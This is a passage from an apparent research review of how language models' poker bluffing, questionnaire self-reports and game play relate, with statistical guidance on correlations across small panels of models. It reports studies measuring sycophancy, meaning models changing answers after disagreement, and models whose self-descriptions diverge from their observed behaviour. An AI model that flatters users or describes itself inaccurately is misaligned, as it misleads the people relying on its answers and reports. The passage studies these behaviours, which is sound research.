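Tests of the agents' behaviour gave mixed results. After an agent first described an opponent in its notes, its play changed about twice as much as the play of agents without memory changed around an arbitrary hand, but the difference was not statistically significant in a paired test (p = 0.26). The descriptions were right about the direction of an opponent's behaviour in 55% of 56 cases, little better than chance. Every agent ran the same model, so there may have been few real differences between opponents to find.

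Among agents given advice, those with memory made simple bluffs more often than those without it (25.0% against 14.0%). Among agents given no advice, those with memory made them less often (16.4% against 19.8%). The same model, playing against copies of itself, therefore made simple bluffs at rates from 14% to 25% depending on the set-up. A gap of that size between two models tested in different harnesses would be poor evidence that the models themselves differ.

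Singla and colleagues also tested the effect of memory, but they measured winnings instead of bluffs. The effect was not statistically significant for any of the three models, and its direction is unclear because the paper labels the two conditions in opposite ways in different places.

### How far models are from strong play

A strong player's bluffs are easier to interpret, because a weak player also bluffs by accident. Early tests found that language models were weak players. *POKERBENCH* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, January 2025) presented models with 11,000 poker situations and compared their choices with those of a solver, a program that calculates near-equilibrium play. GPT-4 scored highest among the models without special training, with 53.55% correct. Smaller models improved markedly after training on solved hands.

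This kind of test measures bluffing poorly. Zhuang and colleagues kept situations in which the solver chose one action more than half the time, and counted that action as correct. If the solver bluffs with a weak hand one third of the time and checks otherwise, a model that never bluffs with that hand gets every answer right, while a model that bluffs at exactly the solver's rate gets a third of them wrong.

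Playing full hands against a strong opponent avoids this problem. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (March 2026) had each model play 5,000 two-player hands against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to equilibrium. They measured results in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands. Strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands in their usual games.

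Luck can easily hide a player's skill over 5,000 hands, so the benchmark uses a method called AIVAT to estimate and remove the effect of luck in the cards and in some actions. AIVAT gives the same precision with about a tenth of the hands. The table shows some of the results in big blinds per 100 hands.

| Player | Result adjusted for luck | Standard error | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 | −26.3 |
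| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 | +29.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 | −30.4 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | 7.7 | −85.7 |
| A program that always folds | −64.6 | 1.7 | −63.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 | −173.1 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished ahead, although the adjusted figures show they were outplayed. Luck still had this much effect after 5,000 hands, so the chip totals from a 1,000-hand tournament are weak evidence of skill.

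A newer paper, *PokerSkill* (May 2026), tested GPT-5.5 against the same opponent. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands. The standard error was 2.5, so the improvement over GPT-5.3 could be chance. When the harness also supplied expert advice on each decision, GPT-5.5's loss fell to 5.7.

Models sometimes made basic mistakes about their own cards. Provost and colleagues found that in about 2% of hands, GPT-5.3 was wrong about whether its two cards shared a suit. *PokerSkill* reports a more extreme case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 held a four and a seven on a board of five, four, three, four and three. That is a full house, but the model wrote that it had a king and a queen and "complete air". A bet with that reasoning would look like a deliberate bluff to anyone reading only the text. The opposite mistake, betting a weak hand that the model believes is strong,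 raises the bluff rate without any intention to deceive.

Other mistakes made the models predictable. When GTO Wizard AI opened the betting, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands and called with nearly everything else. An observant opponent could therefore fold most hands whenever GPT-5.3 re-raised. This is close to the "honest" way of betting that costs a player money, but the result is not evidence that GPT-5.3 was trying to be honest. Provost and colleagues think the models choose the best action for the hand they hold without considering how they would play other hands in the same position.

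The benchmark doesn't penalise that kind of imbalance directly, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents. If betting and checking are equally good at equilibrium, a model can bluff every time or never and lose nothing against GTO Wizard AI. Two models with the same losses could therefore have very different bluff rates.

### Skill or disposition

Differences in poker skill explain at least part of the variation in how models bluff. Models that misread their cards bluff by accident, and models that treat each hand separately miss good opportunities to bluff deliberately. Without further training, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.4 big blinds per 100 hands with an ordinary prompt but only 8.0 with the expert advice in *PokerSkill*, which included rules for choosing hands to bluff on the river. A low bluff rate under the ordinary prompt might just mean that a model doesn't apply what it knows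 about poker.

The case for disposition is that models have stable playing styles that don't track their winnings. In the two-player hands of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini both opened more than 90% of hands when they had the chance to bet first. GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, the best result of the ten models, while GPT-5 mini lost 94.9, the worst. Models with similar tendencies can therefore differ greatly in skill.

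Grok 4's aggression is harder to classify. It won 27.1 big blinds per 100 hands against other language models, with a 95% interval of 15 to 39, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Much of its profit came from large wins over weak players, including GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches. Against GTO Wizard AI, it did about as badly as a program that always folds. The same style could have produced both results, since weak opponents fold or call at the wrong times and a near-perfect opponent does not. The aggression could be a habit, or a reasonable attempt to exploit weak opponents that fails against a strong one.

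Changing the stakes can reveal more, but the results must be interpreted in light of poker strategy. Rong and colleagues raised the big blind from 10 to 200 chips while keeping each player's starting stack at 1,000. GPT-5.4 still entered many hands but raised less often, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed its play. Rong and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's response as a selective reduction in risk. But with only five big blinds, strong players usually either fold or bet everything, so both models' responses could be mistakes, and GPT-5.4's less frequent raising may not reflect caution.

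A better test would hold skill as constant as possible. The harness in *PokerSkill* works out the player's hand and the board, removes clearly bad actions and leaves the model to choose among the rest. If two models still bluffed at different rates when the harness left both betting and checking available, misread cards and ignorance of basic strategy would be unlikely explanations. Researchers could narrow the test further to hands where betting and checking earn the same on average, such as the first player's jack in Kuhn poker. They would also need to run the test both with and without an instruction to play optimally.

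## Questionnaire answers compared with behaviour in language models

Some studies compare unmodified language models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour, checking, for example, whether models that describe themselves as cautious also act more cautiously. Others assign a personality in the prompt and observe how the model plays. Assigning a personality produces much higher correlations, but they mostly show that models follow instructions.

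### Unmodified models

Han and colleagues found in 2025 that questionnaire answers predicted the direction of models' behaviour about as well as chance. One possible explanation is that their questionnaires were written for people, and traits such as extraversion may not describe how language models differ. Contreras (2026) tested this explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using a questionnaire about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing too readily with users.

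The study covered 25 models available in early 2026, from 17 developers. Each model answered 300 items 30 times, always in a new conversation. Contreras looked for groups of items on which models' answers rose and fell together, and found five traits: responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement), guardedness (refusing ambiguous requests), boldness (being original and opinionated), and verbosity (adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help).

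To measure behaviour, Contreras had each model respond five times to each of 20 ordinary user requests, which produced 2,500 responses. Human raters, 151 in total, rated 300 of them. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the full set, except that none of them rated responses from its own developer's models. The table gives correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report and people's ratings | Self-report and judge models' ratings | People's and judge models' ratings |
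|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judge models agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, so there were real differences between the models. Self-reports predicted these differences poorly, with an average correlation of 0.09 with people's ratings (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Random error in the answers can't explain the weak correlation, because each model's scores barely changed between runs.

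Guardedness is the clearest case of models' self-descriptions failing to match people's ratings, because the ratings were most reliable for this trait. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly above average.

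Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but with 25 models the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-rated verbosity also had almost no correlation with the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

For responsiveness, self-report correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Suppose a single underlying quality produced all three measures, and that self-report, the judges' ratings and people's ratings correlated with it at $a$, $b$ and $c$. The correlation between self-report and people's ratings would then be

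$$ac \ge (ab)(bc)$$

because $b^2$ can't exceed 1. The right-hand side is the product of the other two correlations, 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed 0.18 is lower, which suggests that self-report and the judge models share something people don't see, perhaps a common idea of how a good assistant sounds. Differences in length, formatting and enthusiasm didn't explain it. But the shortfall from 0.31 could be chance with only 25 models, and the difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was only just significant (p = 0.04).

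Even so, a researcher who had checked this trait only against judge models would have concluded that the questionnaire worked. The poker bluffing score of Singla and colleagues calls for the same caution, because a judge model decides whether a bluff was intentional.

The requests in this study may also have been too far removed from the questionnaire items, since only four of them targeted each trait. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, avoided that problem by building the test of behaviour from the questionnaire. They took 155 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and rephrased each as a tendency in giving advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that people who are upset with someone should do the same. They generated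 16 dilemmas for each statement, each with one option that fitted the statement and one that opposed it. Human annotators checked the dilemmas, and 2,262 remained.

Taubenfeld and colleagues asked 25 models to rate their agreement with the statements and compared the ratings with the advice the models gave. They used only dilemmas on which people disagreed, so that a model couldn't simply pick the socially accepted answer. Every model rated itself below the midpoint of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. This contrast is weak evidence, because the midpoint of a seven-point scale doesn't have to correspond to recommending the impulsive option in half of the dilemmas. The self-ratings also often failed to predict which models gave more impulsive, empathetic or assertive advice, which is stronger evidence of a mismatch.

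### Recognising what a question measures

Models may answer questionnaires consistently because they can tell what each item is about. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* with eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. They compared each model's questionnaire answers with the probabilities it assigned to prewritten replies to 104 real requests for help or advice. Earlier research with people had linked the replies to personality traits and to values such as benevolence.

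Two Big Five questionnaires ranked a model's five traits in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. The order based on reply probabilities correlated with the two questionnaires at only 0.26 and 0.11. The questionnaires and the replies are related in people, whose questionnaire scores predicted which replies they said were close to their own thinking.

The models were good at identifying which trait a questionnaire item measured. An item that mentions a "forgiving nature", for example, is plainly about agreeableness. On a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, they scored 0.83 for the longer Big Five questionnaire and 0.09 for the replies. Song and colleagues then rewrote the items to make their subject less obvious, changing "Is talkative" to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". Knowing which trait an item measured explained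 49% of the variation in a model's answers before the change and 24% after it. Some of the apparent consistency of a model's personality therefore comes from obvious wording.

The study's measure of behaviour has two problems. A model that usually gives agreeable replies could still assign a low probability to a particular agreeable text. Longer replies also have lower total probabilities regardless of their content, although the study still found a gap between questionnaire answers and replies after adjusting for length.

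### Assigned personalities in economic games

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both players get nothing. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) had 17 open models play this game with €40. Proposers could offer an equal split or keep €32 and offer €8. Responders always faced the €8 offer.

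The prompts assigned each model one of five levels of the Dark Factor, a general tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense. At level 1, the prompt told the model that it rarely harmed others and put fairness and cooperation first. At level 5, it told the model to "ruthlessly pursue" its own interests. Ferraz and colleagues collected more than 400,000 decisions from the models and compared them with those of 4,166 people who had filled in a Dark Factor questionnaire before playing.

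As proposers, the models offered an equal split 91% of the time at level 1 and 17% at level 5. People with the lowest scores offered one 90% of the time and people with the highest scores 34%, so the pattern was the same but stronger in the models.

As responders, the models showed no such trend. On average, they accepted 69% of offers at level 1, 92% at level 3 and 75% at level 5. Individual models differed widely, with five accepting every offer and another accepting only 20%. The human comparison is unusable for this role because the paper contradicts itself. Its introduction describes selfish people as more willing to accept unfair offers, but its results show them accepting far fewer.

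The responders' explanations did change with the assigned personality. Across both roles, the share of explanations that mentioned fairness fell from 89% at level 1 to 9% at level 5. Ferraz and colleagues interpret this as a disconnect between how models process a personality and how they act on it. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for the decision before the justification, so a model could make its usual choice and then explain it in character.

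The two roles may differ because the personality descriptions give proposers clearer guidance. A ruthless proposer keeps more money, but a ruthless responder might take the €8 or reject it out of spite. Ferraz and colleagues gave five of the models a stronger prompt that spelled out what each level meant for the player's payoffs, which came close to telling responders what to do. The assigned personality had a clear effect on responders only with this prompt, which raised the correlation between assigned selfishness and acceptance from −0.29 to 0.46.

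In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 a Big Five personality questionnaire, 20 times each. The models then played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against five fixed strategies, first with no personality information and later with their own scores in the prompt.

In the first set of games, a small test of unmodified models, the questionnaire predicted behaviour poorly. The models had almost identical agreeableness scores (4.24, 4.27 and 4.27 out of 5), but they played differently. GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated the most with opponents who always defected or chose at random. GPT-5 cooperated less than GPT-4o with opponents who returned cooperation, and it often defected in the final round.

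Adding the scores to the prompt made all three models more cooperative. GPT-5's cooperation with opponents who reciprocated rose to nearly 100%. When Sakai and colleagues changed only the agreeableness score, to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 stopped cooperating altogether, even with an opponent who always cooperated. Changing any other trait had less effect.

The wording of the prompts explains much of this. According to the study's appendix, *Prompts used in the experiments*, each score came with a one-sentence description. For an agreeableness score around 4.2, the prompt described the model as "generally cooperative and trusting", and for a score of 1, as strongly prioritising self-interest. The two moves in the game were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", so a model given its own measured scores was also given something close to an instruction to cooperate.

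Sakai and colleagues argue that the models did more than match words in the prompt, because they adjusted to their opponents. GPT-5, for example, still cooperated little with an opponent who always defected. This shows that GPT-5 could balance the personality description against the prompt's stated goal of scoring points, but not that a questionnaire score would predict play without the description.

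Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolative Decoding*, varied a trait gradually instead of assigning a few levels. They wrote one prompt for each extreme of a trait. Each time the model was about to produce a word or part of a word, they calculated its probabilities under the high-trait prompt ($P_A$) and the low-trait prompt ($P_B$), and combined them as

$$P' = \text{softmax}\big(P_A + \lambda\,(P_A - P_B)\big)$$

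The softmax function turns the results back into probabilities that add up to 1. Raising $\lambda$ shifts probability towards words that are more likely under the high-trait prompt.

Yeh and colleagues assigned a model different levels of personality traits and had it divide $100 between itself and a coworker in a dictator game. The amount it gave away correlated with the assigned level of honesty-humility at 0.74, agreeableness at 0.49 and emotionality at −0.03. Research on people has found the same order. The result for emotionality is a useful check because it shows that raising the level of a trait doesn't always make the model more generous. But the description of high honesty-humility given to the model included never taking advantage of others, which leaves little doubt about how to divide the money.

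### Why assigned traits predict play so well

A high correlation between assigned traits and play doesn't validate a questionnaire, because one instruction can drive both the answers and the actions. Suppose an instruction correlates with questionnaire answers at $r_{IQ}$ and with choices in a game at $r_{IG}$. If nothing else connects the answers with the choices, they will still correlate at

$$r_{QG} = r_{IQ} \times r_{IG}$$

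Results from Yeh and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the correlation between questionnaire answers and payouts. The levels of agreeableness they assigned correlated with questionnaire answers at 0.70 and with payouts at 0.49. Multiplying the two implies a correlation of about 0.34 between answers and payouts, roughly three times the figure for agreeableness in people. This is only an illustration, because the two experiments defined agreeableness differently. The same correlation would appear even if the answers the model gives without instructions had no relation to its play.

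The researcher also decides how far apart the assigned personalities are. In the human data that Sakai and colleagues cite, agreeableness averages 3.66, with a standard deviation of 0.72. A score of 1 is 3.7 standard deviations below the average, so it describes someone more disagreeable than almost any real person. Comparing such extremes will produce larger effects than comparing ordinary people, even if the trait works in the same way.

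Experiments with assigned personalities are still useful for simulation, although they can't show what a model's own questionnaire scores predict. They test whether a model associates a trait with roughly the same behaviour as people do, and the ordering that Yeh and colleagues found suggests that models sometimes do.

### Beliefs about characters in the trust game

A model's predictions about how a character would play can also differ from how the model plays that character. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* tested this with Gemma 2 27B and two Llama 3.1 models. The researchers asked each model how attributes such as age, education and openness would affect trust. The model then played the sender in a trust game as 50 different characters. For each attribute, they compared the predicted ranking of groups with their ranking by average amount sent. The table gives the median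 rank correlation across nine attributes.

| What the researchers asked | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which groups are more trusting, without mentioning the game | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Which groups are more trusting, after explaining the game | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| How many dollars each group would send | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Explaining the game didn't improve the predictions overall. Their accuracy depended more on the attribute than on the form of the question. All three models ranked the levels of openness correctly every time, but their predictions about education were always at least slightly in the wrong direction. When asked for dollar amounts, the models also overestimated the share of variation explained by openness by about 55 percentage points.

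These correlations are less precise than they look, because some attributes have very few levels. With three levels, a random ranking has a 50% chance of producing a correlation of 0.5 or higher. An attribute with only two levels, such as whether someone is a US citizen, can only produce a correlation of +1 or −1.

In a second test, the researchers copied a model's stated beliefs into the prompt before it played. Agreement between beliefs and play rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama model and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to almost zero for Gemma. Including the stated beliefs in the prompt seems to have increased their influence on play, at least for the Llama models.

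### Priming and shared causes

If a model answers a questionnaire and then plays a game in the same conversation, the answers are still in its context and can affect how it plays, an effect called priming. The answers and the play can also agree because they share a cause, such as training, and this agreement should remain when the questionnaire and the game take place in separate conversations.

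Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, on four tasks:

- Risk-taking was the number of cards a model turned over in a game with rewards and penalties.
- Sycophancy was how often it changed its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing someone disagree.
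- Honesty was how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy, and how that confidence changed when it reviewed its answers.
- Implicit bias was how strongly it associated social groups with stereotypes.

The experiment varied three things, each with two options, giving eight combinations. The first was the questionnaire, which asked about either the Big Five or specific intentions. A Big Five item might ask whether the model sees itself as cautious, while the matching intention item asks whether it intends to "flip cards carefully" in the card game. The second was whether the questionnaire and the task took place in the same conversation. The third was how the researchers created variation between runs, either by changing technical settings, such as the randomness of the output and the system prompt, or by assigning 30 different personas.

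Big Five scores barely predicted behaviour. Even when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the better of two traits for each task correlated with risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty at only 0.06 to 0.07. Answers about specific intentions predicted behaviour much better. The table gives their correlations with behaviour, calculated across each model's runs and then averaged over the models.

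| Task | Same conversation, varied settings | Separate conversations, varied settings | Separate conversations, personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | no significant change |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

Across the first three tasks, the same-conversation average was 0.40, close to the 0.47 that research on people has found for intentions. Including implicit bias lowers the average to 0.25.

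Sycophancy is the clearest case of priming. The intention questionnaire had two versions for each task, with opposite policies. For sycophancy, one version described using independent judgement and the other described deferring when uncertain. Models tended to adopt whichever policy the questions described, without being asked to. When the researchers moved the questionnaire to a separate conversation, the answers stayed fairly similar, but the behaviour changed and no longer correlated with them.

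The honesty correlation fits a shared cause better, because most of it remained in separate conversations. Across all the tasks, however, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a significantly positive average correlation in separate conversations. Qwen3-235B's average fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

The result for implicit bias calls for more caution. Models gave more stereotyped responses in runs where they stated a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as support for their theory, because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But the analysis itself could have produced the pattern, because it adjusted the sign of each behaviour score to match the policy in the questionnaire. Suppose a model's bias score is always 0.5, and the model rates its intention at 5 when asked about avoiding bias and 3 when asked about answering intuitively.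 If the adjustment reverses the sign for the first policy, the pairs of intention and behaviour scores are (5, −0.5) and (3, 0.5). Their correlation is −1, even though the model's behaviour never changed.

Personas made the questionnaire answers more consistent between conversations but didn't make behaviour match them. Song and colleagues found something similar when they assigned personas by age, gender, education and political views. These personas shifted models' answers to a values questionnaire in much the same way that real groups of people differ, but the shifts in reply probabilities didn't resemble those differences overall. The prompts used by Sakai and colleagues may have had such a strong effect on play because they described cooperation itself, whereas the personas in these two studies described a kind of person.

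Kocielnik and colleagues calculated correlations across runs of the same model, so their experiment can't show whether questionnaires distinguish one model from another. A model with accurate self-reports and constant behaviour would have no variation to correlate. They do report that differences between models' self-reports went with differences in behaviour, and they consider self-reports useful for choosing between models. This conflicts with the results of Contreras, who tested more than twice as many models and used people's ratings.

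### Competing explanations

One explanation for the weak link is that human traits don't fit language models. Contreras provides good evidence that this can't be the full explanation, since a questionnaire based on chatbot behaviour also failed to predict behaviour well. Using human traits could still be part of the problem, because the study didn't test whether the new questionnaire predicted behaviour better than the Big Five.

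Questionnaires may also predict behaviour poorly because their questions are too general. Specific intentions predicted behaviour much better than the Big Five did, which supports this explanation, and the result for honesty suggests that the advantage isn't always due to priming. But specific questions aren't always enough. For sycophancy, they stopped predicting behaviour when the questions and the task were in separate conversations, and Taubenfeld and colleagues found that questionnaire answers predicted behaviour poorly even though they had built each dilemma from a questionnaire statement.

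Self-reports appear to be informative about models' honesty and perhaps their verbosity, but the results for guardedness are consistent with self-reports being uninformative. Even where self-reports don't match behaviour, we still need to explain why they are so stable. Contreras suggests that training teaches models to describe themselves coherently without making their behaviour match the description. Experiments by Song and colleagues support this idea. In four pairs of models, training to follow instructions made answers about values more consistent, but only when an item's wording made it obvious which value it measured.

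If models have learned a way of describing themselves, their answers should depend heavily on the form of the question. Contreras found this pattern after asking 25 models both to rate statements about themselves and to choose what they would do in short scenarios about the same tendencies. The two kinds of question ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07, so they can't both be good predictors of behaviour.

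These results suggest that studies comparing self-report with play in the trust game should ask specific questions, assign the models no personality, and run the game in a separate conversation. In the early trust-game experiments of Xie and colleagues, the prompt had the model state its intentions just before naming a sum, so agreement between the two could be due to priming.

Questions can also be too specific to be useful. When the money is imaginary, asking a model how much of $10 it would send to a stranger is almost the same as having it play the game. A high correlation between its answer and the amount it sends would show little more than that the model answers consistently.

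## What correlations across a few models can show

The poker tournaments described earlier compared six, seven and ten models, and even the largest studies of economic games compared about 25. A correlation across so few models can describe those models accurately but still be poor evidence about others.

### One correlation worked through

Singla and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.571 (p = 0.180) between seven models' average scores and chip winnings. If the two rankings were unrelated, about 18% of panels of seven models would still produce a correlation at least that far from zero.

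A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of true correlations that fit the data. The usual method is Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation $r$ into a number $z$ whose error is roughly normal and depends only on the number of models $n$:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Here $z$ is 0.65 and the standard error is $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$. The range within 1.96 standard errors of $z$ is −0.33 to 1.63, which converts back to a 95% interval for the correlation of about −0.3 to +0.9. These limits are approximate, because the method works best with larger samples and with Pearson's coefficient.

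This interval rules out very little. It excludes almost perfect agreement and a strong tendency for models with better scores to lose chips. It includes zero, 0.9, and the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that are typical between people's behavior in games and their questionnaire answers. Using the correlation of 0.50 calculated from the printed ranks only changes the interval to −0.4 to +0.9.

Singla and colleagues conclude that judging models by one number is misleading, because the two rankings differ. That may be true, but noise could also have caused the differences. DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-5.4 finished only $123 apart after 50 tournaments, and swapping their places would lower the correlation from 0.50 to 0.43. The average scores are even harder to tell apart, because the 95% intervals for all seven models include 0.56. Those intervals seem to come from resampling the nine skills, since Claude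 Opus 4.6's interval is about as wide as the spread of its nine scores implies. If so, a different choice of skills could easily have put the models in a different order.

### How strong a correlation has to be

With few models, only very strong correlations can be statistically significant. The table gives the smallest Pearson correlation that reaches p < 0.05 in a two-sided test, and roughly how often a study would find a significant result if the true correlation were 0.3 or 0.5.

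| Models | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of significance if the true value is 0.3 | Chance of significance if the true value is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 7% | 13% |
| 7 | 0.75 | 10% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 13% | 32% |
| 25 | 0.40 | 31% | 74% |

*The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* recommends calculating the threshold in the second column while designing a study, and asking whether an effect that large is plausible. For seven models it usually isn't, because a correlation of 0.75 between a questionnaire and a game would be several times what researchers find in people.

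The table also shows why a non-significant result from a small panel is poor evidence that two measures are unrelated. If the true correlation were 0.5, about four in five studies with seven models would miss it. Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting the effect they expect, which requires approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{z_\rho}\right)^2 + 3$$

models, where $z_\rho$ is the Fisher transformation of the true correlation. That works out at about 85 models for a true correlation of 0.3 and 29 for 0.5. For a correlation of 0.1, it is nearly 800.

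A permutation test avoids the assumptions behind these formulas. The researcher keeps one ranking fixed, puts the other in every possible order, and counts how often the correlation is at least as strong as the real one. This is a sensible method for small panels, but it has a limit of its own. With $n$ models there are $n!$ possible orders, and two of them, perfect agreement and perfect reversal, tie for the strongest correlation. The two-sided p-value therefore can't be lower than

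$$\frac{2}{n!}$$

With four models, the smallest possible two-sided p-value for a rank correlation is 2/24, or 0.083, so no result can be significant at the 0.05 level. With five models the minimum is 0.017, but the next strongest result has a p-value of 0.083, so the correlation is significant only if the two rankings match exactly or are exactly reversed. With seven models the p-value can be as low as 0.0004. A permutation test on the ranks that Singla and colleagues print gives a p-value of about 0.27.

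### Why significant results exaggerate

Suppose the true correlation between two measures is 0.3 and many teams each test seven models. Only correlations stronger than 0.75 in either direction will be significant, so every significant positive result will be at least 2.5 times the true value, and these results will average about 0.83. About 6% of the significant results will be negative.

Bertoldo, Zandonella Callegher and Altoè (2022), in *Designing Studies and Evaluating Research Results*, illustrate the problem with a well-known brain-imaging study of 13 people. The study found a correlation of 0.88 between how distressed people felt when other players left them out of a game and activity in a brain region involved in physical pain. With 13 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.55 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation had been 0.25, the study would have found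 either no significant correlation or one more than twice as large as the true value.

The exaggeration grows as statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, falls. Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, simulated studies comparing the averages of two groups. At 80% power, the significant results overestimated the true difference by about 13% on average. At 10% power, they averaged 2.9 times the true difference, and 92% of the significant results in the right direction were more than double it. A panel of seven models has roughly 10% power to detect a true correlation of 0.3.

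This exaggeration comes from paying attention only to significant results. If every team published its correlation whatever the p-value, the average across teams would be close to the truth, so Singla and colleagues were right to report a non-significant one. In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, Toffalini and Altoè (2026) argue that calculations of exaggeration are of limited use for planning studies, but more useful for teaching and for discussing studies that did not follow good practice. The last use is often relevant to a striking correlation from seven models, because it is hard to know how many unremarkable correlations went unpublished.

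### More hands do not add models

A correlation across models has only one data point per model, however many poker hands each model plays. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published about 180,000 hands for each of ten models, so a correlation between bluff rates and any other measure would have ten data points and would need to exceed 0.63 to be significant.

Extra hands do help in one way. Random error in either measure pulls the observed correlation towards zero, an effect called attenuation. If the reliabilities of the two measures are $R_x$ and $R_y$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected correlation is approximately

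$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

With a true correlation of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the observed correlation would be about

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.7} \approx 0.32$$

Collecting four times as much data on each measure would raise the reliabilities to about 0.86 and 0.90, and the expected correlation from 0.32 to 0.44. But it would hardly narrow the 95% interval, because there would still be only seven models. The interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.9 around a correlation of 0.32, and from about −0.5 to +0.9 around 0.44.

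Researchers sometimes divide an observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_x R_y}$ to estimate the true one. Contreras did this for the 25 models whose self-reports barely matched people's ratings of their behaviour. The reliability of the ratings was between 0.31 and 0.62, so even perfect self-reports could not have correlated with them at more than about 0.55 to 0.78. The correction raised the correlation for verbosity from 0.40 to 0.71 but left the other four traits between −0.18 and 0.26, so noisy ratings can't explain most of the mismatch. The correction also magnifies the uncertainty. Before correction, the interval for verbosity was −0.18 to 0.70, and dividing its upper end by the same factor gives an impossible correlation above 1.

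A worse mistake is to treat repeated runs as separate models. If a researcher entered seven models' results from 50 tournaments as 350 independent observations, a correlation of only 0.11 would look significant. When looking for groups of related questionnaire items, Contreras avoided this by giving each run a weight of 1/15. Each half of the data contained 15 runs per model, so each model counted once.

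Someone choosing among only these seven models could treat them as the whole population rather than a sample, and with enough hands would know the correlation between their trust and bluffing scores almost exactly. That correlation wouldn't support the claim that trust and bluffing go together in language models generally, and developers will soon replace these seven models anyway.

### Related models and unusual models

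The formulas so far assume that each model is an independent data point, but models from one developer often share training data and methods. In Affonso's games, for example, Anthropic's four larger models cooperated at almost the same rate. If those four also bluffed rarely, a scatter plot would show four points supporting a link between cooperation and honesty, but all four could reflect the same training decisions.

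The cost depends on how similar the related models are. If a panel of $n$ models has $m$ from each developer, and models from the same developer correlate at $s_x$ on one measure and $s_y$ on the other, the panel is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,s_x s_y}$$

independent models. Take 24 models, four from each of six developers, with a similarity of 0.8 on both measures. The effective number is about eight, and the smallest significant correlation rises from 0.40 to about 0.71. The adjustment would vary in practice, since OpenAI's models differed from one another far more than Anthropic's did.

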